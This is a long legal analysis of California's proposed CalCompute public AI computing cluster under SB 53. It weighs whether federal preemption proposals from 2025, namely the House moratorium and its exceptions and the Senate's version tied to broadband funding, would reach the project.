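# CalCompute and federal preemption: would exceptions for AI compute and adoption protect California's public cloud project?

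## What CalCompute is and what California has done about it

CalCompute is a proposed public computing cluster for artificial intelligence in California. Such a cluster is a large set of specialised chips, in one or more data centers, that users reach over the internet. It supplies compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. State law requires a design for CalCompute but does not require anyone to build it. Even the design requirement takes effect only once the Legislature sets aside money for it, which apparently had not happened by early December 2026.

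The order is in one section of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which is better known for the safety duties it places on developers of the largest AI models. Since 2025, the White House and members of Congress have put forward texts that would override state AI laws. Several include exceptions for laws that help people adopt AI, or for laws on compute and data centers. Such an exception might protect CalCompute even if the rest of SB 53 is overridden. No federal statute overriding state AI laws was in force in early December 2026, so most of the federal texts are proposals, and newer ones may have appeared since.

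### SB 53 in outline

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in 2026. Its main part covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heaviest duties and must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and may not punish safety staff who disclose serious dangers. The Attorney General can sue a large developer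 for up to $1 million per violation of the publication and reporting rules. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach as letting companies design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to check their claims.

### The CalCompute section

The part of SB 53 that concerns CalCompute is Section 11546.8 of the Government Code. Subdivision (a) creates a consortium inside the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), the state agency that also contains the Department of Technology. The consortium's task is to write "a framework for the creation of a public cloud computing cluster".

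Subdivision (b) requires the framework to advance "the development and deployment of artificial intelligence that is safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", at a minimum by fostering research that benefits the public and by widening access to computational resources. These aims mostly promote AI. But the four adjectives qualify them, and a hostile reader could take the adjectives as a sign that California wants to steer AI development as well as promote it.

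Subdivision (c) requires the consortium to make "reasonable efforts" to have CalCompute established within the University of California "to the extent possible". This is a weak preference, so the consortium could still complete its work if the university declined or another host made more sense.

Subdivision (d) is firmer, requiring CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", staff to operate and maintain it, and staff to train and support its users. The section does not name the owner, but since the cluster is to be public and preferably part of the university, the natural reading is that the state or the university would own the machines. That would rule out a CalCompute that rented all its capacity from a commercial cloud company. Some renting may still be possible, because the list of what CalCompute must include is expressly not exhaustive.

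Subdivision (e) requires the consortium to follow labor and workforce law. Subdivision (f) then gives GovOps until January 1, 2027 to send the Legislature the consortium's report, which must contain seven things:

- a survey of the public, private and nonprofit cloud computing that California already has
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, with possible sources of funding
- a recommended governance structure and plan for running it
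- recommended terms of use, including a process for choosing which users and projects get time on the machines
- an analysis of the state's technology workforce, with fair routes into it and CalCompute's part in them
- a detailed description of any proposed partnerships, contracts or licences with companies and other non-government bodies, showing that they comply with (c) and (d)
- ways to give priority to the existing public sector workforce

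The consortium has to work out what CalCompute would cost. SB 53 does not estimate the cost or authorize buying hardware. After the consortium finishes its report, the Legislature would still have to decide whether to build CalCompute.

The consortium has 14 members under subdivision (g). The Secretary of Government Operations appoints eight: four from the University of California, other academic research institutions and national laboratories, and four experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labor organizations whose workers are affected by AI, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three members from stakeholder groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates. Members are reimbursed for expenses but not paid, under subdivision (h), and the consortium dissolves once the Legislature receives its report, under subdivision (i). Subdivision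 (j) allows the University of California to accept private donations for CalCompute if the cluster is established there.

Under its last subdivision, (k), Section 11546.8 "shall become operative only upon an appropriation in a budget act, or other measure". An appropriation is a legislative decision to set aside public money for a purpose. Until the Legislature passes one for the purpose of this section, the section is enacted but has no practical effect. No consortium exists in law, and GovOps does not have to submit a report to the Legislature.

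Even in full operation, the CalCompute section would place no duty on any private company. It gives duties only to state officials, legislative leaders and the consortium's unpaid members. Companies come in only as possible partners, and the consortium must account for those deals. The section also carries no penalty, so nobody would be fined if GovOps missed its deadline. SB 53's fines apply to breaches of its chapter on frontier developers, in the Business and Professions Code, and its whistleblower rules, in the Labor Code, have their own remedies. These features matter a good deal for federal texts aimed at state laws that regulate AI, because it is hard to identify anyone the CalCompute section regulates.

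### From SB 1047 to SB 53

CalCompute predates SB 53. The Legislature first considered it in 2024 as part of SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. That bill combined CalCompute with much heavier obligations on developers than SB 53 has. They included annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a new regulatory board, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. The California Legislature's digest of SB 1047 describes the cluster in nearly the same words as the present law. Under SB 1047, the report would have been due on January 1, 2026, a year earlier than under SB 53, and the provisions would have become operative only once a budget act appropriated money for them. SB 53 also accepts an appropriation in any other measure, so its supporters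 do not have to wait for the annual budget.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and convened a working group to advise on frontier AI. Before the group had finished, Senator Scott Wiener revived CalCompute in SB 53. In early March 2025, the bill covered only CalCompute and whistleblowers (AGORA, *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)*, 2025). CalCompute was Section 1, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis listed the consortium as the bill's first provision.

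The transparency and incident-reporting duties were added later in 2025. The UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group for the project, describes the finished bill as a response to the working group's recommendations. By then CalCompute had become less prominent. A later California Legislature analysis lists it fifth, after the reporting rules and the reviews of the law's definitions, and it is Section 3 of the enacted text. Newsom signed the bill exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047.

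This history gives modest support to treating CalCompute as a separate project that shares a bill with the safety duties. For a time, CalCompute made up most of SB 53, and the bill had no reporting regime for frontier developers that the project could support. But CalCompute was first proposed in a safety bill, and a court interpreting a federal preemption clause would start from the enacted text of both laws and might give the drafting history little weight.

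### Money, members and the report

CalCompute's present status depends on subdivision (k), and the evidence on funding is consistent but indirect. In May 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition said on its website that the Legislature had not appropriated any money. The coalition was proposing candidates for all the seats at the time, but acknowledged that the consortium could not be formed until the money came.

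The most recent account is StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (December 1, 2026). Daniel Romo, who directs a body that calls itself the 2026 CalCompute Consortium, told the outlet that the state had left CalCompute out of its budget at the May review. An independent group that was already working with GovOps then decided to form a consortium itself. "GovOps gave us their blessing and we moved forward," Romo said.

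An omission in May is not conclusive, because California's governor revises the budget proposal that month and the Legislature passes the budget afterwards, so legislators could have put the money back. That is unlikely, because Romo's group gives the missing money as the reason it had to organise on its own, and as late as November GovOps was still recommending a way to pay for CalCompute. An appropriation for the purposes of Section 11546.8 could be in the main Budget Act of 2026 or in a bill amending it, such as AB 113, the California Legislature's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026), which changes dozens of items. It could also be in an ordinary bill, because (k) accepts an "other measure". Those texts would settle the question, but on the reports available in early December 2026, the section is very probably not in operation.

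The 14 seats appear to be empty. Web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no appointments by the Secretary of Government Operations, the Speaker or the Senate Rules Committee. Romo's group is a different body from the consortium in the statute, despite its name and the agency's goodwill. It includes researchers from seven California universities, as well as outside organizations such as Empire AI, New York's public computing initiative. The group chose its own members, but the statute has three public authorities appoint the consortium's members and reserves three seats for labor.

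In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, listed the report as due on January 1, 2027 and showed no filing date. Some report may well arrive on time, since Romo's group expects to publish one by January 1 that maps who in California has computing capacity, who needs it and how institutions could share it. A non-profit also called CalCompute has sought donations for its own framework report, which it describes as due to the Legislature, though it states that it "is not a government agency".

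Legislators can read and use such work. On a strict reading, however, it would not be the report that subdivision (f) requires, because that report has to come from the consortium through GovOps, under a section that is not yet operative. It also would not dissolve the consortium. If the Legislature funds the section after January 1, 2027, the deadline for the report will have passed before the duty to report begins, so it would make sense for the funding measure to set a new date.

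GovOps also wants the cluster to be used for safety research. Its November 16, 2026 report on AI safety legislation calls for a publicly owned and operated CalCompute on which independent researchers could test advanced AI systems and look for security risks, according to StateScoop. The agency proposes to fund it with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that review AI models for safety risks. Newsom signed a law for certifying these organizations in September, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

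Romo welcomed the emphasis on independent testing but called oversight "such a small aspect" of the project's purpose, which Romo saw mainly as giving communities some control over the technology. The difference also has legal consequences. Section 11546.8 takes nothing from private companies, but a CalCompute that was funded by a surcharge and existed partly to examine developers' models would be much easier to describe as AI regulation, and the arguments that protect the present section might not apply to it.

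### The universities' own plans

California's public colleges and universities are also considering their own data centers. These plans are separate from CalCompute, even where the same institutions are involved. inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026), a CalMatters story from November 23, reports that all three public systems are looking at in-house alternatives to commercial products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The University of California had made no formal proposal and had just announced another agreement with OpenAI to supply ChatGPT to students. California State University mentioned only "initial conversations" with the other two systems.

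The community colleges have gone furthest. The California Community Colleges' *The Future of Learning and Generative Artificial Intelligence Budget Request*, written for the 2027–28 state budget, asks for $9 million in one-time funds and $12 million in ongoing funds, the $21 million total given in press reports. The one-time money would buy chips suited to running AI models rather than training them. These would go to CENIC AIR, a shared computing resource that California research institutions already use. The ongoing money would pay for hosting, power, staff and training. All 116 colleges would gain access through a partnership with the University of California San Diego, its supercomputer center and CENIC, the organisation behind CENIC AIR. *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms* (Bruch, 2026) describes the supercomputer center's existing work to open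 advanced computing to education.

The request does not mention CalCompute or depend on Section 11546.8. The money would come from the part of the state budget that Proposition 98 reserves for schools and community colleges, and the main use would be teaching, such as faculty-vetted AI tutors. A CalCompute consortium would have to include CENIC AIR in its survey of existing infrastructure, and might well want to build on it. But the colleges could get their chips in 2027 even if CalCompute were still unfunded, and a federal measure that disabled the CalCompute section would not by itself stop them. News that California is building AI data centers therefore does not show that CalCompute is under way.

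### Preemption, moratoriums and exceptions

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. A state does not have to repeal a preempted law, but courts will not enforce it to the extent that federal law displaces it.

SB 53 itself preempts local rules adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. That clause would apply to a city's own safety code for frontier developers, but not to a city's purchase of a computing cluster for its libraries, because buying computers does not regulate how a developer handles risk. Every preemption clause has limits like this, and the way to find them is to read first what the clause covers.

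A moratorium is a form of preemption in which the federal government bars states, for a fixed period, from enforcing laws that regulate AI. Government Technology used the word in 2025 for a provision in President Donald Trump's spending package, the "big, beautiful bill". When a moratorium expires, states can enforce their laws again unless Congress has extended it.

An exception takes certain laws out of a rule that would otherwise cover them. If a sign bans vehicles from a park but excepts ambulances, the exception is irrelevant to the benches, which the ban never covered. Similarly, federal preemption may not cover the CalCompute section in the first place, and people who argue that an exception makes CalCompute safe have sometimes skipped that question.

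SB 53's own drafting gives CalCompute a little protection. The act is severable, so if a court strikes down one provision, the others survive wherever they can work without it, and the CalCompute section plainly can work without the safety duties. The act also gives way to federal law only "to the extent that it is preempted". These clauses govern what is left of SB 53 after federal preemption. The wording of the federal law determines how much it displaces and whether it treats SB 53 as one law or as several.

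Three questions follow for each federal text:

1. Does it reach the CalCompute section at all? The answer depends on which state laws the text covers, for instance only those that "regulate" AI, and on whether a section that binds no private party is one of them.
2. If it does, does an exception save the section? Here the aims in subdivision (b) and the public cluster in subdivision (d) have to fit the particular words of the exception, including any conditions attached to it.
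3. Could CalCompute suffer indirectly? The federal government can withhold grants from a state because of its AI laws without displacing any of them. A state that lost money over SB 53's safety duties would have less to spend on everything else, and CalCompute does not yet have even the appropriation that would start its design.

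## The House moratorium of May 2025 and its exception for laws that help AI deployment

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass H.R. 1, President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Congress removed the moratorium before the bill became law, so it never took effect (Bullock 2025, *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*). California enacted the CalCompute section of SB 53 four months after the House vote, but the moratorium covered both existing and new state laws, so it would have applied to SB 53 had it survived. The Senate reused most of the House's wording.

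The House text probably did not cover the CalCompute section. If it did, its exception for laws that help AI deployment would probably have protected the section, but only if a court judged the section separately from the rest of SB 53.

### The House text

The moratorium is in section 43201(c) of the US Congress's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. For ten years from enactment, no state or local government could enforce its own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, if the technology had "entered into interstate commerce".

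An earlier committee draft of the moratorium covered laws "regulating" AI but did not include the words "limiting" or "restricting". *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the House added those two words, the reference to interstate commerce and an exemption for criminal penalties before the vote.

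The exceptions are in a "rule of construction", a paragraph that tells courts how not to read the moratorium. Under it, a state may still enforce a law that meets these conditions:

- **Facilitation exception.** The law's "primary purpose and effect" is to clear away legal obstacles to AI or to "facilitate the deployment or operation" of it. Alternatively, it is to "streamline licensing, permitting, routing, zoning, procurement, or reporting procedures" in a way that helps people adopt AI.
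- **Requirements clause.** The law places no "substantive design, performance, data-handling, documentation, civil liability, taxation, fee, or other requirement" on AI. Two kinds of requirement are allowed: those that federal law imposes, and those in generally applicable laws that treat comparable non-AI systems in the same manner.
- **Fee clause.** The law imposes no fee or bond, unless the charge is "reasonable and cost-based" and treats AI like other systems that perform comparable functions.

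A law must meet all three conditions, because the word "and" connects them. A separate exception covers provisions whose violation carries a criminal penalty, but it does not help CalCompute because the CalCompute section has no penalties.

The House text did not put any state's federal grants at risk, so CalCompute could not have suffered indirectly through lost funds under this version. The $500 million in the text was for the Department of Commerce to modernize federal computer systems. The Senate's changes in June added the link to state broadband money.

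### Whether the CalCompute section regulates AI

The CalCompute section creates a body inside a state agency and requires it to write a report. That is not regulation in the ordinary sense, but the House text does not define "regulating", and specialists disagreed about how broadly the word applies.

Frazier and Thierer (2025) discuss what counts as regulation in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation. They quote a legal dictionary that defines regulation as control by rule or restriction, but they also cite the legal scholar Barak Orbach, who observes that regulation often enables or facilitates an activity without restricting anything. They conclude that the moratorium would at least cover state laws that set standards for AI or impose liability, taxes or fees on it. They found it unclear whether the moratorium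 would cover laws that set up voluntary mechanisms to enable AI activity. CalCompute is close to that uncertain category because nobody has to use it.

Hendrix (2025), in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, collected comments from eight contributors, two of whom interpreted the phrase "otherwise regulating" in nearly opposite ways. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute thought the test was simply whether a law singles out AI for regulation. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) thought the phrase was much broader. Venzke argued that to regulate means to control, and that a speed limit regulates cars and bicycles without singling out either.

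The CalCompute section mentions AI by name, but Chilson's test asks whether a law singles AI out for regulation, and the section does not tell anyone how to build, sell or use an AI model. It should also fall outside Venzke's broader definition, because commissioning plans for a public cloud does not yet control anyone. The words "limiting, restricting" support this reading, since courts often interpret a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific terms before it.

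The facilitation exception gives opponents of CalCompute a serious counterargument. The exception would seem unnecessary if the moratorium covered only laws that restrain AI, and courts try not to read a clause in a way that makes it redundant. Opponents could therefore argue that "regulating" must include facilitating, and that a law that helps AI survives only if it meets every condition of the exception.

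However, the exception is not strong evidence that the main clause is broad, because it would have an effect even if "regulating" has a narrow meaning. Suppose a state opens its roads to driverless taxis, under the same safety standards and permit fee as other taxis. That law regulates AI systems in the ordinary sense, but its main purpose and effect is to let them operate, so the exception would protect it. Congress also often writes rules of construction like this one to reassure people about things that were never at risk.

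If the wording remained ambiguous, a court might apply the presumption against preemption, under which federal law displaces traditional state powers only where Congress has clearly chosen to. Frazier and Thierer expect that this could lead courts to read "regulating" more narrowly. They add that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies when a federal statute expressly preempts state law, as the moratorium would have.

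### Laws about a state's own use of AI

The requirement that the AI has "entered into interstate commerce" gives CalCompute another defense. The CalCompute section concerns a cluster that the state or its university would own, not any AI model that someone has put on the market.

The House definition of an "AI system" includes hardware that "operates, in whole or in part, using artificial intelligence". The cluster would not meet this definition merely because people run AI on it, but it might if, say, a machine-learning program scheduled its jobs. California's requirement that the cluster be "fully owned and hosted" would then be a rule about an AI system, but it would apply only to the state's own machine.

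In 2025, analysts disagreed about how the moratorium would affect state governments' own use of AI. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) rated enacted state laws by how likely the moratorium was to void them. Haykel thought it was unlikely to void two laws on government use, because neither seemed to regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce. One was California's SB 896, which governs state agencies' use of generative AI and requires annual analyses of the threats it poses to critical infrastructure. The other was New Hampshire's HB 1688, which forbids agencies to use AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public.

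The office of Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, interpreted the moratorium's scope differently. According to its *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025), the moratorium did not appear to stop states from enforcing laws about their own development of AI, but it would preempt laws on how states buy and use commercially available AI. The summary gives the same New Hampshire law as an example of a law that would be preempted.

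Cantwell's distinction fits the words somewhat better. A product that a vendor sells across the country has entered interstate commerce, and a state law forbidding agencies to use it in certain ways limits it, at least for those customers. But Cantwell opposed the moratorium and had a reason to emphasize its breadth. Zweifel-Keegan took no firm position in *Policy analysis*, written for the IAPP, and found the effect on states' internal AI governance "less clear" than the effect on laws for private companies. That analysis covered the committee draft, which did not yet mention interstate commerce.

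Both Haykel's and Cantwell's reasoning would protect CalCompute, Haykel's because it is an internal state project, and Cantwell's because building a public cluster is more like a state developing its own AI than like a rule about commercial products. The part of the section closest to Cantwell's category is the requirement that any proposed deals with companies comply with the ownership rule. Haykel rated a Maine law on facial surveillance as possibly at risk partly because it bars officials from making agreements with third parties. But Maine's law prohibits a use of AI, while California's ownership rule limits how the state may obtain computers and so far binds only the consortium's plan.

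### Whether there is anything to enforce

The House text barred states from *enforcing* laws, and it is hard to see what enforcing the CalCompute section would involve. Officials would carry it out by appointing members, reimbursing their travel and sending a report to the Legislature, without compelling anyone outside government to do anything.

Other parts of H.R. 1 support distinguishing between enforcing a law and implementing or administering it. The moratorium uses only "enforce", but a few lines later the bill forbids the Secretary of Health and Human Services to "implement, administer, or enforce" a federal Medicaid rule, and the next section uses the same three verbs for another rule. The moratorium and the Medicaid sections both come from the House Energy and Commerce Committee's part of the bill, so the contrast deserves some weight. It is not conclusive, because different people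 may have drafted them and the Medicaid sections are addressed to a federal official.

The text also would not have stopped California from funding the project. According to Cantwell's summary, states could still pass AI laws but would have little reason to pass ones they could not enforce. An appropriation for CalCompute would not depend on enforcement, because it would achieve its purpose as soon as the consortium could spend the money.

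A challenger might also have had trouble getting into court. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary on the Senate's later version, Arnold and Bullock (2025) expect that any company or individual could have sued to stop a state from enforcing a law against them. But California would not be enforcing the CalCompute section against anyone, including a commercial cloud company that disliked having a public competitor. The nearest thing to enforcement would be a lawsuit to make GovOps deliver an overdue report, and the state would be the defendant.

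The CalCompute section does not restrain AI, concerns no product in interstate commerce, and leaves nothing for the state to enforce. Any one of these points would have kept it outside the moratorium, and together they make a stronger defense than any exception.

### Applying the facilitation exception

If, however, a court took the broadest view and held that even a law promoting AI regulates it, CalCompute would need the exception. The court would then have to decide whether the section's primary purpose and effect is to facilitate the "deployment or operation" of AI.

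There is good evidence that CalCompute's purpose fits the exception. The CalCompute section of the state law says the project's aim is to advance "the development and deployment" of AI, and the House exception also uses the word "deployment". The California Governor's Office (2025) announcement of the signing listed the consortium under "Innovation" and the developers' publication duties under "Transparency". A governor's announcement is weak evidence of what a legislature meant, but this one agrees with the text of the law.

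Much of CalCompute's work would be research, but the House exception includes only deployment and operation, not development or research. A California Senate floor analysis describes CalCompute as a platform "to expand safe and equitable AI research". Deploying a model normally means putting it to work for users, and a doctoral student who trains an experimental model and writes a paper about it may never deploy anything. Zweifel-Keegan's analysis paraphrases the exception as protecting laws that facilitate "development and deployment". That would match the CalCompute section almost exactly, but the wording the House passed was narrower.

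An opponent could even cite SB 53. Its chapter on frontier developers defines "deploy" as giving an outside party a frontier model to use, modify, copy or build into other software, but excludes making a model available mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate it. That definition applies only within the chapter and could not control the meaning of a federal statute. But it shows that California's legislators did not regard research access as deployment in the same act that covers CalCompute.

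The word "operation" fits CalCompute better. Anyone who runs a model on the cluster, whether for a clinical study or a public service, operates it, and the section requires staff to keep the platform running and help people use it. Training a new model fits the word less well, because the model does not exist until training is done. How much of CalCompute's work would count as operation therefore depends on how users would divide their time between training and running models, which the consortium's recommendations would influence.

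The exception also depends on a law's "effect". The section has had none so far because the Legislature has not funded it. With funding, its direct effect would be a report, which would not run any AI models. If a court looked only at immediate results, the section would fail this part of the exception. A more sensible court would look at the effect the law is designed to have. Governments begin building things by planning them, and it would be strange to protect a law to buy a computing cluster but not the law that orders its design. A court that insisted on immediate results would also have to accept that the section does not immediately restrain AI, which would make it hard to explain why the section needed an exception at all.

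An opponent could also argue that the adjectives "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" state the primary purpose, and that access to computers is only the means. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, another contributor to Hendrix, noted that the House text sharply separated laws that facilitate deployment from laws that require accuracy or robustness. A law that does both might fall outside the exception.

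As the section stands, though, the adjectives guide the consortium and do not set conditions for any model. The exception also depends on a law's *primary* purpose, so a law with secondary purposes can still qualify, just as a program to build safe roads is still mainly a program to build roads. The risk of preemption would be greater if the state turned the adjectives into terms of use, for instance by denying computing time to projects that failed an ethics review.

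The streamlining alternative is much less useful. The CalCompute section does not simplify a licence, permit, zoning rule or purchase. If anything, it adds procedure, because the consortium must describe every proposed partnership and recommend a process for choosing users. The finished cluster would not change procurement procedures, even if it spared each campus from buying its own machines. The Senate later loosened the streamlining wording a little, according to Arnold and Bullock, who did not think the difference was very significant. The new wording would not have changed the result for CalCompute.

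The CalCompute section would more likely than not satisfy the facilitation exception, mainly because of the word "operation". This is a weaker defense than the argument that the moratorium did not cover the section at all.

### All of SB 53 or the CalCompute section alone

The analysis so far treats the CalCompute section as the "law" in question, but if the law is SB 53 as a whole, CalCompute loses the exception. The act is titled "Artificial intelligence models: large developers", and its findings are mostly about transparency, incident reports and catastrophic risk. They mention California's universities and the benefits of AI, but not a computing cluster. No court would find that the primary purpose and effect of SB 53 is to facilitate deployment. The act would also fail the requirements clause, because it obliges developers to publish documents about their models. Bullock thinks a court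 would probably not consider SB 53 generally applicable, since it imposes new requirements specifically on AI companies.

The whole-act reading also weakens CalCompute's position outside the exception. SB 53 as a whole plainly regulates AI, so California could no longer argue that CalCompute regulates nobody. It would have to rely on the word "enforce" and argue that the moratorium stopped it from enforcing SB 53 against developers but not from holding consortium meetings.

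One good textual argument supports this reading of the House text. The conditions in the facilitation exception apply to "any law or regulation", while the criminal-penalty exception applies to "any provision of a law or regulation to the extent that" violating the provision carries a criminal penalty. The drafters distinguished a law from a provision, which suggests that "law" in the facilitation exception means the whole enactment.

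The arguments for judging the CalCompute section on its own are stronger. SB 53 added separate material to three California codes, and the CalCompute section is now in the Government Code, among rules about a state agency. Under SB 53's severability clause, the section could survive without the safety duties. The whole-act reading would also make the status of the same words depend on what else was in the bill. SB 53 began without the transparency duties, and it would be odd if adding them had removed CalCompute's protection even though the project itself hadn't changed. Legislators could then have restored that protection by passing the identical section as a separate bill.

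Commentators with very different views of the moratorium also assumed that it would apply provision by provision. Frazier and Thierer wrote that if a state added an AI-specific duty to a general privacy law, the moratorium could block that duty and leave the rest of the law in force. Cantwell likewise expected it to disable only the parts of privacy laws that apply to AI systems. Zweifel-Keegan agreed, assuming the remaining parts were severable. None of them was writing about a bill that combines regulation with a public project, but the same reasoning applies to such a bill.

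Haykel was less sure that courts would agree on how much of a law to examine. Tennessee's ELVIS Act amended an existing law on the commercial use of a person's identity so that it protects voices against AI imitation. A court could examine the amendment, which is mostly about AI, or the whole statute, which is not, and Haykel expected litigation with an unclear outcome. Tennessee would want the court to examine the whole statute, while California would want it to examine only the CalCompute provision. A court that accepted Tennessee's argument could not reject California's opponents merely because they asked it to examine the whole statute.

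Still, it is more natural here to consider the section alone. The contrast between "law" and "provision" is a real problem for that reading, but a court would have to give it great weight to make a plan for a university cluster depend on the rest of the bill.

### Whether a law must meet every condition

The other structural question is whether a law needs to meet all three conditions or only one. Venzke thought the word "and" plainly required all three, so a law had to help AI, impose no special requirements on it and charge no improper fee. Many general laws on privacy or civil rights would meet the last two conditions but fail the first, because their purpose is not to help AI. Venzke noted that the House had revised other parts of the moratorium and left the "and" in place.

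Several supporters understood the text differently. Frazier and Thierer list the conditions as separate exceptions, so a law qualifies if it meets any one of them. Representative Jay Obernolte of California told a House hearing that states could still apply consumer protection laws that do not target AI, according to the IAPP. Under Venzke's reading, the exception would not protect most of these laws, so they would survive only if they did not regulate AI.

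However, treating any one condition as sufficient leads to absurd results. A flat ban on chatbots would be exempt under the fee clause because it charges no fee. SB 53's safety duties would also be exempt, since they carry penalties but no fees. A more plausible version of the supporters' view is that a law must either facilitate AI or avoid special requirements on it, and must meet the fee clause in both cases. Arnold and Bullock report that the Senate later rearranged the paragraphs, probably to make clear that the fee condition applied in both cases. The House may have intended this too, although it did not write the exception that way.

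The table shows how each reading would apply to SB 53 and to the CalCompute section, if the moratorium reached them.

| How the conditions combine | All of SB 53 as one law | The CalCompute section alone |
|---|---|---|
| All three must be met (the literal text) | Not exempt | Exempt if it facilitates deployment or operation |
| Facilitation or no special requirements, plus the fee clause | Not exempt | Exempt, because it places no requirement on AI and charges no fee |
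| Any one is enough | Exempt, which cannot be right | Exempt |

If we consider the section alone, the dispute over "and" matters less to CalCompute than it did to privacy laws. The section easily meets the requirements clause and the fee clause. The literal reading adds only one more test, the facilitation exception, which raises the doubts about research and present effect.

### If CalCompute opened with fees and safety tests

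The current CalCompute section is easy to defend partly because it does little. A working CalCompute would have customers and rules. Suppose the Legislature builds it at the University of California, and a start-up rents some of its chips for a month to train a medical model, at a price that covers the university's costs. Under the terms of use, the start-up must put the finished model through safety tests and give the university the results before releasing the model.

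The House text allowed fees that were reasonable, cost-based and equal for AI and comparable systems. If CalCompute charges an AI start-up the same rate per chip-hour as a team simulating the weather, the charge should qualify. It is also doubtful that a price a customer agrees to pay for a service is a fee that a law "imposes". A higher rate for AI projects would be riskier, because the requirements clause also lists fees and permits them only in federal law or in general laws that treat other systems the same way. According to StateScoop, GovOps favors raising money through a surcharge on developers' fees for outside safety reviews. If the Legislature adopted it, that surcharge would be riskier still, because developers would pay it whether or not they used CalCompute, and it is hard to call a charge cost-based when the payer receives no computing in return.

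The safety tests would be harder to protect. A test that a model must pass is a performance requirement, and an obligation to hand over the results is a documentation requirement. Both would apply only to AI, so a statute or regulation that contained them would fail the requirements clause. If "and" is read literally, the facilitation exception would then not apply, however much the cluster helped people run AI. California would have to argue that the moratorium did not cover the tests at all.

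It would argue that these are conditions for using state property. A university can require training before anyone uses its electron microscope, and people would not normally call that a regulation of microscopes. The start-up could avoid the tests by renting from a commercial cloud company. If the tests appeared only in a contract, they might not be a "law or regulation", and the university's natural remedy for a breach would be to end the start-up's access. Courts have similarly distinguished between a state that does business in a market and one that regulates it.

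But the House text contained no exemption for state property or contracts, and Cantwell's summary lists Maryland's AI Governance Act as an example of a preempted law. That act forbids agencies to buy AI systems that do not meet its requirements. This condition, too, affects only companies that choose to deal with the state. If Maryland could not enforce it, California might be unable to enforce a statutory condition on the use of CalCompute. On Arnold and Bullock's account, the start-up could also sue, because the state would now be enforcing the condition against a particular company.

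Much would depend on how far the condition reached. California could defend a check that a training run is not producing malware with some confidence, because the check concerns what happens on the university's own machines. A test before release would be harder to defend, because it affects a product that the start-up will sell elsewhere after its month on the cluster ends. If the terms also required the start-up to test every other model it had made, on anyone's machines, California would be using access to CalCompute as leverage over the market. A statute requiring all models trained in the state to pass the same tests would be regulation on any definition, even if the Legislature put it in a chapter called CalCompute.

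SB 53 does not settle any of this, since it asks the consortium only to recommend terms of use. If the House text had become law, putting the tests in the same statute as the cluster would have given an opponent who favored the whole-act reading a way to challenge the entire project, whereas tests in a separate measure could have been preempted without affecting the cluster.

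## The Senate versions of June 2025, which offered money for AI infrastructure

In June 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the House moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. It also proposed $500 million in new funding for states to spend on AI infrastructure. California could probably have competed for a share for CalCompute once it was ready to build the project, but it is unclear whether the money would have covered the design study that the CalCompute section orders. In return, California would have had to stop enforcing its laws regulating AI. The Senate removed the whole provision on July 1.

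### From a ban to a funding condition

The Senate had a procedural reason to change the House text. H.R. 1 was a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, such a bill may not contain provisions that leave the budget unchanged or affect it only incidentally. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pointed out in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that a ban on enforcing state laws was unlikely to survive that rule on its own.

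Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's chair, therefore tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund for extending high-speed internet. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, grants the money to states, which pass it on to "subgrantees" such as internet providers.

The committee released its first text on June 5. The full wording, which appears in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), would have changed the BEAD statute in six ways:

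- A "project" would mean a subgrantee's undertaking to "construct and deploy infrastructure for the provision of" either broadband service or AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The existing definition covers only broadband.
- The "construction and deployment" of such AI infrastructure would join the list of uses for which states may award BEAD money.
- The program would receive another $500 million.
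- States would have to certify to NTIA that they were complying with the moratorium.
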